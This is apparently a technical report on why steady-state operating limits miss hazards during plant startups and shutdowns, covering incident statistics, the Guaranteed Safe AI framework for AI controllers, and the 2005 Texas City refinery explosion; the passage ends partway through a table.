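# Startups, shutdowns and other transitions in process plants: why steady-state operating limits miss their hazards, and how to specify them for an AI controller

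## What an operating envelope is, and what startup and shutdown do to it

Oil refineries and chemical plants turn raw materials into products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating them. Most large ones run continuously, taking in feed and turning out product day and night for months or years between stops. Engineers design such a plant around its steady state, in which flows, levels, temperatures and pressures stay roughly constant. Everything else is transient operation, which includes starting up, shutting down, waiting on standby, switching from one piece of equipment to another, and recovering from an upset. Incidents are more frequent during these transitions, according to *Introduction to Operational Readiness*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Yet plants' written safe limits mostly describe steady running. Human operators have long filled the gap with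 procedures and experience, which an AI controller given only the list of limits would lack.

### How a continuous plant runs

Sensors in the plant measure temperature, pressure, flow, liquid level and sometimes chemical composition. A control loop connects one of these sensors to a device that can change the reading, usually a valve. If the target level in a drum is 50 percent and the level rises to 55, the loop opens the outlet valve a little, then closes it again as the level falls back. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. Operators in a control room watch them, change their targets and take over by hand when a loop does not work properly.

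Alarms and interlocks add protection beyond the control loops. An alarm alerts an operator when a reading has drifted too far. An interlock acts without the operator, blocking an action or shutting equipment down when a set condition is not met. The most important interlocks run on their own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls. *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* (2021), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), calls this separate hardware a safety instrumented system.

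Written procedures cover what the automation leaves to people, such as which valve to open first and what to check before the next step. *Operating procedures*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends separate procedures for startup, shutdown, commissioning, temporary operation and emergencies, among others. It also recommends ordering the steps of a startup or shutdown so that linked units resume or stop together safely.

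### The envelope as a box

Safe operating limits are the highest and lowest values of a measured quantity beyond which the plant may be damaged. Steel may weaken above one temperature and turn brittle below another. A pump may overheat if too little liquid flows through it. In the United States, the federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of deviating from them.

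Together the limits form the operating envelope. Write the plant's readings as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and give each reading xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The plant is inside its envelope when

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

With two readings the envelope is a rectangle, with three it is a box, and with a thousand it is a box in a thousand dimensions. An engineer can review the limits line by line, and a computer can check them many times a second using only the present readings. But the inequality has no term for what the plant is currently doing or what it did an hour ago. The CCPS glossary counts a departure from either the limits or standard operating procedures as a deviation, so an operator can commit a deviation while every reading stays inside the box.

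### Phases and modes

An operating mode is a named condition of the plant with its own intended settings. AIChE's *Operating Mode*, a glossary entry, gives startup, normal operation, shutdown, product transitions, cleaning and maintenance as examples. The US rule uses the word "phase", and paragraph (f) requires written steps for seven of them:

- initial startup
- normal operations
- temporary operations
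- emergency shutdown
- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- startup after a turnaround (a planned stop for inspection and repair) or after an emergency shutdown

Four of the seven phases are startups or shutdowns. The rule requires steps for each phase, but it lists operating limits as a separate item and does not explicitly require each phase to have its own limits. A plant could meet that wording with seven sets of steps and a single table of limits.

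The CCPS guideline divides startups and shutdowns more finely, into ten transient operating modes. Its chapters pair each of five kinds of shutdown with the startup that follows it. The five are a normal shutdown, a planned shutdown of one process, a planned shutdown of a whole facility, an unscheduled shutdown after something abnormal, and an emergency shutdown. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper based on the guideline, explains the reason for the pairing. An emergency shutdown may damage equipment or leave it in a safe state that differs from the usual one, and the ordinary startup procedure may then be written for a condition the equipment is not in.

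The guideline covers a narrower range of operations than this report means by transient operation. CCPS leaves out product grade changes in a polymer reactor and a refinery's switch from summer to winter operation, because plants make these changes routinely and usually without stopping. It also leaves out improvised recovery from situations that have no procedure.

### Three ways a transition defeats a fixed box

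**Variables must cross their normal limits.** Starting a plant means establishing stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures, according to *After Harvey*, a 2017 alert from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) to plants restarting after a hurricane. Before startup, the vessels may be cold or empty and there is no flow, so any minimum-flow limit suited to steady running is already broken. The design intent also changes between modes. A line that should carry flow in one mode may have to carry none in another, as the consultancy Primatech points out in *Addressing Modes of Operation in Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)*.

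Widening the box until it includes startup also lets in unsafe conditions. Take a furnace that heats oil flowing through tubes. It is safe at rest, with no oil flow and no fire, and in steady running, with full flow and full fire. The smallest box that contains both conditions must let flow and fire each take any value from zero to full, so it also allows full fire with no flow, which overheats the tubes and can burst them. Separate upper and lower bounds on flow and fire cannot express that the two have to rise together.

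**Alarms and interlocks set for normal running do not suit startup.** An interlock that stops the furnace when oil flow is low is valuable in steady running, but at startup it may prevent the furnace from starting, so the crew bypasses it for a while. Primatech says a runaway reaction may be more likely during startup because operators have to bypass key safeguards. CSB adds that many automatic systems are under manual control during startup, while numerous activities go on at once. People therefore do more of the work of controlling the plant while some of the automatic protection is off.

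In nuclear power, limits can differ between operating modes. A 1980 reactor specification from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets conditions on the power supply and backup of safety equipment. If the plant fails to meet them, operators must bring the reactor to hot standby within 1 hour, to hot shutdown within the next 6 hours and to cold shutdown within the following 30 hours. The requirement does not apply in two of the reactor's numbered modes. An operating envelope drawn as a box cannot represent this dependence on mode, the sequence of steps or their deadlines.

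**Safety depends on past steps.** The simplest case is a rate of change. In Chemical Processing's interview *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), the process safety specialist Trish Kerin described an unusually fast rise in temperature as an early warning that can appear while the temperature is still within bounds. Detecting it requires at least two readings and the time between them.

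Other histories are harder to recover. HSE warns that restarting a batch reactor after its agitator has failed may set off an uncontrollable reaction. Chemicals can build up without reacting much while the agitator is stopped, then react together when it restarts. At the First Chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, a distillation column had been out of service for five weeks. Staff believed it was isolated and on standby, as they had intended weeks earlier. CSB investigators found that about 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, had remained inside, and that steam leaking through manual valves had kept heating it until the column exploded.

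A danger of this kind is a sequence-dependent hazard, meaning that it depends on what happened earlier, in what order and for how long. Plants guard against it partly by inspecting equipment before a restart. The US rule requires a pre-startup safety review only for new facilities and significantly modified ones. But AIChE recommends a readiness check after every kind of shutdown, even short ones where nothing changed, because incidents at restart have often come from physical conditions that were not quite what people intended.

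### Lighting a fired heater

A fired heater burns fuel gas in a brick-lined chamber, the firebox, to heat a liquid in tubes. Suppose the firebox holds 100 cubic meters and an operator is about to light the burner. The firebox is cold, its pressure is normal, the fuel valve is closed, and a fan is blowing air through the firebox at its full rate of 50 cubic meters a minute.

The same readings can come from two different histories. In one, the fan has been running for ten minutes, and a spark does nothing until the fuel valve opens and the burner lights. In the other, the fan started ten seconds ago, and the closed fuel valve leaked overnight until the firebox held 10 percent gas. Natural gas explodes in air at concentrations between roughly 5 and 15 percent, so a spark would ignite the whole chamber.

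Blowing out the gas beforehand is called purging, and a simple calculation shows why its length matters. If the air mixes perfectly with the gas, the concentration after t minutes is

c(t) = c₀ · e^(−Qt/V),

where c₀ is the starting concentration, Q the air flow and V the volume of the firebox. From 10 percent, two minutes of purging bring the gas down to 3.7 percent, and ten minutes to 0.07 percent. Two minutes would be enough on average, but real fireboxes mix imperfectly and pockets of gas linger in corners, so the longer purge buys a margin. The requirement that follows is about time and order: no spark until air has flowed at the full rate for ten unbroken minutes with no fuel entering. A failed attempt at lighting puts new gas into the firebox, and the ten minutes start again. There is a second deadline after the purge. HSE warns that furnaces may explode if ignition of the fuel is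 delayed, because gas gathers between the opening of the valve and the arrival of the flame.

Fixed limits can distinguish the two histories if they include another variable, such as a gas detector reading or a timer that counts minutes of purging. A gas detector samples only one spot, though, and the chamber may hold pockets of gas elsewhere. Burner controls do use purge timers as interlocks. A purge timer records the past, so a limit on it is a rule about sequence, and engineers added it because they already understood this hazard. For every other sequence-dependent hazard in the plant, somebody must first work out which part of the history to record.

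### Where the hazard review looks

The usual method for finding such things is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, one of several methods the US rule accepts. A team divides the plant into sections and states what each is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature to produce deviations such as "no flow" or "more temperature". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and recommends changes where the safeguards look weak. The rule requires that the team have expertise in engineering and operations, that at least one member have experience of the process, and that the study be revalidated at least every five years.

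A HAZOP examines only deviations from the intent it starts from. Primatech reports that some companies study only normal operation. The most thorough remedy is a separate study for each mode, but few companies do this because of the effort. More often, the team adds "startup" as one extra deviation or labels a few causes with their mode. Primatech observes that by then, members who have worked through normal operation are hard to motivate for more. A team that considered the heater only while it was burning steadily could work carefully and still never examine the purge.

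### Guaranteed-safe AI and the same gap

Deciding which limits to write down matters more when software must be proven to meet them. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems in critical uses should carry a quantitative guarantee of safety, because testing can always miss a failure. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain; for a refinery or chemical works, this would be a plant model. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or, where a full proof isn't feasible, a bound on the probability that it does not. The AI itself can remain a black box. One example the paper gives of a specification already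 in routine use is a guarantee that a controller will keep a physical system within a safe region.

If that region is the box of normal limits, the proof has the same defects as the box. During startup the engineers must either suspend the specification, which leaves nothing to verify, or widen it until it allows full firing with no flow. For the heater, the result then depends on the plant model. If the model tracks unburned gas and its ignition, the verifier could trace an early spark to an explosion that exceeds the pressure limit, and so reject the controller. A model built from records of steady running would not include that gas, so the verifier would find no violation and approve a controller that lights an unpurged firebox.

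Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is no better than its model, and give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller acting once a second through a twelve-hour startup, n is 43,200, and an ε of one in a million gives a bound of about 96 percent. Estimating ε is also hardest during startup, because plants produce far less data then than in steady running. Writing the purge into the specification itself makes the guarantee depend less on the model, because the verifier can reject an early spark from the order and timing of the controller's actions, even if the model omits the gas. The framework allows such specifications to be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time.

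## How many incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other transitions

In published counts, startups, shutdowns and other transitions account for anywhere from under a tenth of incidents to about half, depending on the sample and the definitions. Two figures have nevertheless become standard. In a 2018 digest on startups and shutdowns, CSB wrote that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and that 50 percent of incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. CSB took both figures from other sources and did not report how long plants spend in these conditions.

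### Where "five times" and "50 percent" come from

CSB's footnote for "five times" cites *Guidelines for Safe Process Operations and Maintenance*, a 1995 CCPS book. The book's source is a 1992 list, published by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, of large property losses in the hydrocarbon and chemical industries. The figure is therefore more than thirty years old. Such a list can show how many losses happened during startup, but it would not normally include the hours plants spent starting up.

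It is also unclear what "five times more often" compares. CSB adds that a majority of incidents occur during startup, although startup is only a small part of a plant's operating life. If "five times" means incidents per hour, the two statements conflict. Suppose a plant spends a fraction p of its time starting up and the rest running normally. With a fivefold hourly rate, startup's share of the incidents is

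5p / (5p + 1 − p),

which exceeds one half only when p is more than one sixth. The plant would have to spend two months of every year starting up. If "five times" compares raw numbers instead, with five startup incidents for each one in normal running, the majority follows easily, but none of the later counts comes near that proportion.

CSB attributes the "50 percent" figure to what it calls a 2010 study of incidents in refining. The source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article in which two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, present a HAZOP method for procedures. They write that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in transient operations, yet has "50+%" of its incidents then. They cite three 1998 articles by a consultant, I. M. Duguid, for this claim and report no operating hours of their own. By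 the end of the article, they apply the 50 percent figure only to incidents of medium or higher risk.

Ostrowski and Keim also define transient operations very broadly. Their list includes running with a major pump out of service, processing an unusual feedstock, responding to critical alarms, and loss of containment (material escaping from the equipment). They use the list to set the scope of hazard reviews, and Duguid may have sorted incidents differently. But a count that did use it would class every leak as a transient operation, even one that began during steady operation.

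A decade after the 1998 articles, Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, reported on a database that had grown to about 1,000 major incidents. The plant was not in normal operation in 45 percent of them. The share was 37 percent for incidents before 1970, 50 percent in the 1970s, 47 percent in the 1980s, 42 percent in the 1990s and 47 percent from 2000 to 2005. The earliest and latest periods each contain less than half as many incidents as any decade between them, so their figures are less reliable. Over the same sixty years, the share of incidents with a missing or inadequate HAZOP fell from 60 to 27 percent. Better reviews may still have made transitions safer, because the share of incidents outside normal operation can stay level while incidents of every kind become rarer.

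Duguid's 45 percent appears to include maintenance. The database's codes for operating mode look like abbreviations for startup, shutdown, abnormal, maintenance and normal. Duguid also recommends telling operators that over half of all incidents occur during shutdown, startup, maintenance and abnormal operations, but does not reconcile "over half" with 45 percent. So the best available successor to the "50 percent" figure is somewhat lower, and some of the incidents in it probably happened while people were repairing equipment.

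### Counts that separate the operating modes

The most detailed breakdown comes from two insurance engineers. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, examined 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015. Each had cost more than $50 million in property damage and lost business, and the costliest reached $1.5 billion. About half were at refineries. Jarvis and Goddard assigned every loss to one of four modes:

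- normal, with the plant in steady state and within its normal operating limits
- maintenance, including preparing equipment for the work and putting it back in service
- non-routine or infrequent, such as startup, planned shutdown, batch operations, equipment switching and grade changes
- abnormal or unplanned, from upsets and operation outside safe limits to emergency shutdowns

The paper gives the percentages separately for two groups of losses. In 43 cases the pipe, vessel or seal itself failed, mostly through corrosion, without anyone operating it outside its safe limits. The other 57 had other causes. Converting the percentages back into whole numbers of losses and adding the groups gives 36 losses in normal running, 17 in maintenance, 30 in non-routine operation and 17 in abnormal operation. Counting the last two categories as transitions gives 47 losses. A separate table of triggering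 events adds up to the same 30 and 17, which confirms the conversion.

Startup accounts for 19 of the 47 incidents and equipment switching for 9. Planned shutdown accounts for none, although engineers usually mention startup and shutdown together. Planned shutdowns could still carry a small risk that a sample of a hundred incidents missed. Three years after the study period, a catalytic cracker at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded during one. Power failures are the largest group among the unplanned events, with four.

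Jarvis and Goddard also describe startup failures in which crews skipped procedures, had no checklists, were too few for the work or lost information between shifts. Several furnaces were lost where operators shut off fuel gas with manual valves and had no formal checklist to keep the steps in order. This is the same kind of hazard as the unpurged firebox, and the closest that any of these counts comes to showing that sequence was the cause.

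The percentages in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) come from the 2016 edition of the same 100-loss analysis, in which 57 percent of losses were failures of operations and 63 percent of those came during transitions. Clarke announces a review of 140 major losses over 25 years, but the percentages don't come from that larger sample, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

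Transitions account for a much lower share of smaller incidents. Since March 2020 a federal rule has required owners of fixed facilities in the United States to notify CSB of any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage. CSB publishes short summaries of some that it did not fully investigate. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 81 summaries in the first three volumes (the number is given as 83 in its conclusion). It places 41 incidents in normal operation and 25 in maintenance on stopped equipment, which leaves 15, or 19 percent, for startup, shutdown and temporary operation together, compared with 47 percent for the insurance losses.

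These 81 incidents are a selection, about a sixth of the serious incidents reported in the rule's first five years. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 3 of Chemical Incident Reports* puts the total at over 500. The summaries also depend on what companies told CSB. About a third of the incidents happened outside petroleum and chemical manufacturing, in industries such as food and paper.

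Europe's accident databases give a similar result. Yalcin, Ciftcioglu and Guzel (2023), in *Human Factors Analysis by Classifying Chemical Accidents into Operations*, sorted 251 reports, mainly from European, French, German and Finnish collections, into 91 accidents during processing, 66 during maintenance, 53 during loading and unloading, 24 (about 10 percent) during shutdown or startup, and 17 in storage. The sample includes only accidents with at least one human error, so it leaves out purely mechanical failures. In 22 of the 24 shutdown and startup accidents, the causes included weaknesses in the organization's procedures or oversight, compared with 58 of the 91 during processing. ARIA's *Startup/restart or shutdown operations* (2020), a bulletin from the French accident database, also attributes most accidents in these phases to organizational causes such as poor procedures and training,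 but gives no count.

CSB's full investigations can support either a high or a low figure. *After Katrina* (2005), a CSB bulletin for plants restarting after the hurricane, reports that three of the 38 significant incidents CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred during the startup of continuous equipment. Those three were 8 percent of the incidents, but they killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count excludes startups of batch processes and maintenance after a power outage, which the bulletin mentions separately.

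*Process Safety Incidents* (Baybutt, 2016) analyzed 68 completed CSB investigations and found problems with non-routine operations in 62 percent of them, and in 64 percent of the 28 that fell under the US process safety rule. But Baybutt was counting contributing issues, and incidents had five of these on average and as many as 13. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary of the same research, describes this issue as abnormal or non-routine work, which could include repair jobs as well as startups. The 62 percent therefore measures how often investigators found fault with the handling of unusual work, and it can't be compared with a share of incidents by operating mode.

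### From shares to rates

If transitions took up half of a plant's time, it would be unsurprising for half its incidents to happen then. What matters is the rate ratio: incidents per hour in transitions divided by incidents per hour in steady running. Let A be the number of incidents in transitions, B the number in steady running, and p the fraction of time spent in transitions. The total number of hours cancels out, leaving

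R = (A / p) ÷ (B / (1 − p)) = (A / B) × (1 − p) / p.

If p is 10 percent, the second factor is 9, so an even split of incidents gives a rate ratio of 9. Chemical Processing gives figures of "less than 10%" of the time and "50+%" of the incidents, so the ratio would be at least 9 if both figures were right.

For the other counts, maintenance has to be excluded from both the incidents and the hours, so p becomes the fraction of the remaining time spent in transitions. Jarvis and Goddard's 47 losses in transitions and 36 in normal operation then give a ratio of about 12, and Al-Douri and colleagues' 15 and 41 give about 3. Yalcin and colleagues' accidents during processing and during shutdown or startup give a little over 2. All three ratios assume that p is 10 percent, and the table shows how they change with other values.

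| Incidents in transitions and in steady running | 2% of time in transitions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 49 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Jarvis and Goddard: 47 and 36 | 64 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Al-Douri and colleagues: 15 and 41 | 18 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Yalcin and colleagues: 24 and 91 | 13 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Halving the assumed time in transition roughly doubles the ratio, so that assumption matters as much as the choice of data. Still, every entry is above 1. Transitions would be no more dangerous per hour than steady running only if they occupied at least 27 percent of the time in Al-Douri and colleagues' sample, and 57 percent in Jarvis and Goddard's. A refinery unit that runs for years between planned stops spends far less time than that in transition, but a batch plant that fills, heats and empties its reactors several times a day might spend that much.

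The same arithmetic works for startup alone. If plants run steadily for 90 percent of the time and are starting up for 1 percent, Jarvis and Goddard's 19 startup losses imply a loss rate during startup nearly 50 times the rate during steady running. If startups take 3 percent of the time, the ratio is 16. It would fall to the traditional "five times" only if startups took about 9.5 percent of the year, or five weeks.

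If the incidents are independent, random variation alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6 for Al-Douri and colleagues' 3.3, and 7.6 to 18 for Jarvis and Goddard's 12. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

### Why the counts disagree

Definitions explain much of the difference. Jarvis and Goddard put upsets, blockages and excursions beyond safe limits in their abnormal class, and all 17 of those losses count as transitions here. Al-Douri and colleagues have no such class. The closest, temporary operation, covers only temporary measures a plant takes because of an upset. If a running plant drifts out of control and explodes, they would probably classify the accident as normal operation. Counting Jarvis and Goddard's 17 abnormal losses as normal operation lowers their ratio from 12 to about 5.

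The figure is worth looking at without the abnormal class because many accidents begin with an upset, and counting the last hour before an explosion as "abnormal" makes abnormal operation look dangerous almost by definition. Startup and equipment switching don't have this problem, because the crew knows in advance when it will do them. They account for 28 of the 100 losses.

Maintenance has the opposite effect on the other study's figure, lowering it. Al-Douri and colleagues count work on running equipment as normal operation, and 10 of their 41 normal incidents involved maintenance. Without those 10, their ratio rises from 3.3 to about 4.4. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026) describes a May 2025 incident at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, where a maintenance worker took apart a fitting on a live chlorine line after the operations team had isolated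 a nearly identical line by mistake. This would be a maintenance incident under Jarvis and Goddard's definitions but a normal one under Al-Douri and colleagues'.

With both adjustments, the two ratios are about 5 and 4.4, assuming that transitions take 10 percent of the time. The adjustments are rough because the hours in each class would shift along with the incidents. Still, they suggest that the two samples differ more in how incidents were labeled than in the plants themselves. Counting maintenance as a transition, as Duguid appears to do, would have a larger effect than either adjustment. Al-Douri and colleagues' sample would then have 40 incidents in transitions and 41 in normal operation, close to the familiar "50 percent."

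Incident size may explain some of the remaining difference. Jarvis and Goddard include no losses below $50 million and acknowledge that they may miss accidents with many casualties but modest damage. The CSB rule covers incidents with at least $1 million in damage or at least one serious injury. If startup accidents tend to be severe, they will make up a higher proportion of very large losses than of all losses. CSB's three startup incidents, with 22 deaths in total, fit that pattern but are too few to establish it.

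### Corrosion strikes mostly in steady running

In Jarvis and Goddard's sample, 31 of the 36 losses in normal running were failures of the equipment itself, such as a pipe that had corroded through. Corrosion progresses over months or years, whether or not anyone changes the plant's settings, so most of these failures will occur during normal running, where the plant spends most of its time.

Separating the two groups changes the rate ratio drastically. If plants spend 10 percent of their time in transitions, the ratio is about 3 for equipment failures and about 65 for everything else. The second figure is uncertain because only five losses in that group happened outside transitions, and reclassifying two of them as transitions would raise it to more than 100. It is still clear enough that, apart from losses due to corrosion and similar damage, very few of these large losses began in a plant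 that was running steadily within its limits.

Eight of the 43 equipment failures occurred during startup, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that had gone unnoticed in steady running. They account for nearly half of the 19 startup losses. Even if a crew or controller performs every step in the right order, a pipe that inspectors should have condemned can still burst.

Al-Douri and colleagues likewise find that equipment condition was the most frequent primary cause, in 22 of their 81 incidents. Such failures can be among the deadliest. In May 2026, a chemical tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and killed 11 people, ten months after an inspection contractor found its walls thinner than the safe minimum (Rush, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*). The CSB is still determining the cause. Better startup and shutdown rules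 would prevent few accidents caused by equipment condition, just as an inspection program would do little to prevent an explosion in an unpurged furnace.

### The missing hours

None of these studies measured how long plants spent in each mode, so every rate ratio above is uncertain, including the one implied by the 10 percent that ExxonMobil's engineers quoted. The time spent in transitions also varies greatly between plants. Clarke notes that many units now run so long between planned stops that operators can work for years without experiencing a transition. For such a unit, 2 percent of the time may be a better guess than 10, which would make the ratio higher. Its crew will also have had less practice when a transition comes.

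Hours and incidents must also be counted using the same definition of transient operation. Ostrowski and Keim's list includes running with a major pump or boiler out of service, which can last for weeks. By that definition, a plant could easily spend more than 10 percent of its time in transient operation while starting up and shutting down for only a few days a year. Counting incidents by a broad definition and hours by a narrow one inflates the ratio.

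Even with perfect records, incidents per hour may be the wrong measure for a startup. If a startup that used to take 12 hours now takes 24, and the chance of an accident during it stays the same, the hourly rate falls by half although nobody is safer. Incidents per startup would avoid this problem, but these studies also lack a count of startups. Companies could work out both the number of startups and the hours they took from the flows, temperatures and valve positions that their control systems already record continuously.

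The counts classify incidents by what the plant was doing. They don't record whether readings were within their limits beforehand or whether a different order of steps would have prevented the incident. Jarvis and Goddard list an excursion beyond safe operating limits as the trigger for only 2 of their 47 transition losses, but others may have crossed a limit before the explosion. The share of incidents that a table of fixed limits would miss is therefore unknown, and finding it would require reading investigations one at a time.

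### Whether better counts are coming

CSB is the obvious body to supply these figures. In 2016, Baybutt urged it to describe the attributes of each incident in a standard appendix and to build a searchable database from them. Under its reporting rule, CSB posts the site and date of each incident and whether there was a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. It does not list the operating mode, so researchers have to infer it from the written summaries. The fourth volume of summaries, from February 2026, brought the total to 94.

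The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has continued to publish despite repeated attempts to close it. In September 2026 it released its final report on an explosion and fire at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). The White House had sought to eliminate CSB in its fiscal 2026 budget, but Congress provided $14 million to fund it until September 30, 2026, as King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* records another proposal to eliminate its funding. Congress has not settled a full-year fiscal 2027 budget for the agency, which is presumably operating under the stopgap law that funds the government in the meantime.

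## Texas City, 2005: a column filled during startup with its outlet shut

On March 23, 2005, a vapor cloud exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Operators were restarting a distillation column after a month of maintenance, and for more than three hours they had pumped liquid into it without letting any out. For its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board tested the column's instruments and reviewed five years of its control-system records. The report shows how much the liquid level in the column differed from the level displayed in the control room.

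In 1996 Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, reviewed 15 years of its own records and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than in normal operation. Company guidelines therefore called for extra, experienced staff whenever a unit started up. On the day of the explosion, the only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

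### The column and its intended startup

The column, called the raffinate splitter, was 170 feet tall with an inside diameter of 12.5 feet. It separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons used in gasoline, into light and heavy parts. Feed entered near the middle. A pump circulated liquid from the bottom through a furnace, and the heat drove vapor up through 70 trays to the top. In steady operation, about 40 percent of the feed left the top as light raffinate, and the rest left the bottom as heavy raffinate through an outlet valve leading to storage tanks. A control loop adjusted this valve to hold a constant liquid level at the base of the column.

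The startup procedure had three main steps. Operators were to fill the base until the level instrument read 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet of liquid. They were then to put the outlet valve in automatic with a target of 50 percent, so that heavy raffinate would start flowing to storage. Finally, they were to heat the circulating liquid to 275°F at no more than 50°F an hour.

### From first feed to ignition

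The night crew began filling the column at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the instrument read 99 percent, or just under 9 feet. The true level was about 13 feet. The crew then paused the startup with the outlet valve shut. The procedure covered only a single continuous startup, with no instructions for stopping partway or resuming with a different crew. The operator who had filled the column went home before the shift change without recording which steps he had completed, so his successor had only one vague line in the logbook.

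That morning, the day operator at the control board understood that he was not to send heavy raffinate to storage because the tanks were full. The operators outside thought the instruction was about light raffinate. At 9:40 the board operator opened the outlet for three minutes and shut it again. Feed resumed at 9:51, at about 20,000 barrels a day. The crew lit the first two furnace burners at 9:55 and two more at 11:16.

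At 12:41 p.m. the pressure reached 33 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric, because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left in the top of the column. The crew thought the column was overheating, so they vented gas and cut back the furnace. The board operator was also growing concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving. He began opening the outlet at 12:42, but liquid did not flow until 12:59. By 1:04 liquid was leaving the column faster than it entered.

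Opening the outlet at ten in the morning would have kept the column from overfilling, but opening it three hours later probably hastened the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the column passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) gives the feed temperature as 126°F at 1:01 p.m. and 260°F at 1:10 p.m. The column now held slightly less liquid, but the liquid was hotter and took up more room. Vapor bubbles that had been collapsing in the cold liquid above them stopped collapsing, which raised the level further. Venting the gas had also lowered the pressure, which lowered the boiling point.

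At 1:14 the liquid spilled into a pipe meant for vapor, which ran 148 feet down the side of the column to three relief valves. Cold raffinate standing that high exerts about 43 psi at the bottom. With the 21 psi already in the column, the pressure at the valves was well above their settings of 40 to 42 psi, and all three opened. In six minutes they released about 51,900 gallons toward a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air and no flare to burn what came out. The drum and stack together held only 22,800 gallons. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, but about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack and evaporated as it fell.

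The vapor ignited at 1:20, most likely at a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum. Operators had shut off the furnace fuel five seconds earlier, but nobody had stopped the feed. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, and 66 of the injured were seriously hurt. CSB found that none of the contractors in the area was essential to the startup.

### Why the level reading fell as the column filled

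The level instrument covered only the range from about 4 to 9 feet above the bottom of the column. Its sensor was a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. As the liquid rises around a displacer, it pushes up harder, and the instrument converts the apparent loss of weight into a level. Once the displacer is fully submerged, adding more liquid doesn't change the upward force. The force then depends on the liquid's density, as AIChE (2007) explained in a safety bulletin, and density falls as the liquid heats up.

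Tests by CSB make it possible to reconstruct the error. When submerged, the instrument read 100 percent in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705, and 78 percent at 0.55. Buoyancy is proportional to density, so the submerged reading was

reading = 100% × s / 0.705,

where s is the specific gravity. Cold raffinate has an s of about 0.67, which gives 95 percent. At 300°F, s is about 0.55, which gives 78 percent. During the startup the reading sank from 97 to 78 percent, almost exactly as the formula predicts for a displacer at the bottom of a deep, warming pool. Heating made the liquid expand and also made it less dense, so it raised the true level while lowering the reading. The board operator expected the level to drop as the column warmed up, and the display appeared to confirm it.

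Poor calibration made the false reading more convincing. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the column was part of a different process. By the same proportional rule, an instrument calibrated for hot raffinate would have read 100 percent or more all morning. That reading would have shown that the liquid was above the instrument's range, but not whether it was at 10 feet or 150 feet.

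The other checks on the level did not help. A separate high-level alarm never sounded because its parts were worn and binding. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years. The alarm linked to the faulty instrument sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but high-level alarms were not unusual during startups of this column.

### How fast the column filled

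The operators could have detected the overfilling without a level instrument, by comparing the flow in with the flow out. If F is the feed rate, O the outflow and A the cross-sectional area of the column, the level h rises at

dh/dt = (F − O) / A.

The column's cross-sectional area is π × (12.5/2)², or 122.7 square feet. A barrel is 5.61 cubic feet, so 20,000 barrels a day is about 4,680 cubic feet an hour. With the outlet shut, the level rises by 4,680 / 122.7, or 38 feet an hour. At that rate the liquid would cross the instrument's 5-foot range in eight minutes.

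The table compares this calculation with the levels the CSB worked out afterward. The calculation starts from the 13 feet of liquid the night crew left and stops adding liquid at 12:59, when outflow began.

| Time | Level shown by the instrument | Level calculated from feed alone | Level according to CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 8.9 ft | 13 ft | about 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 ft | 67 ft | 67 ft |
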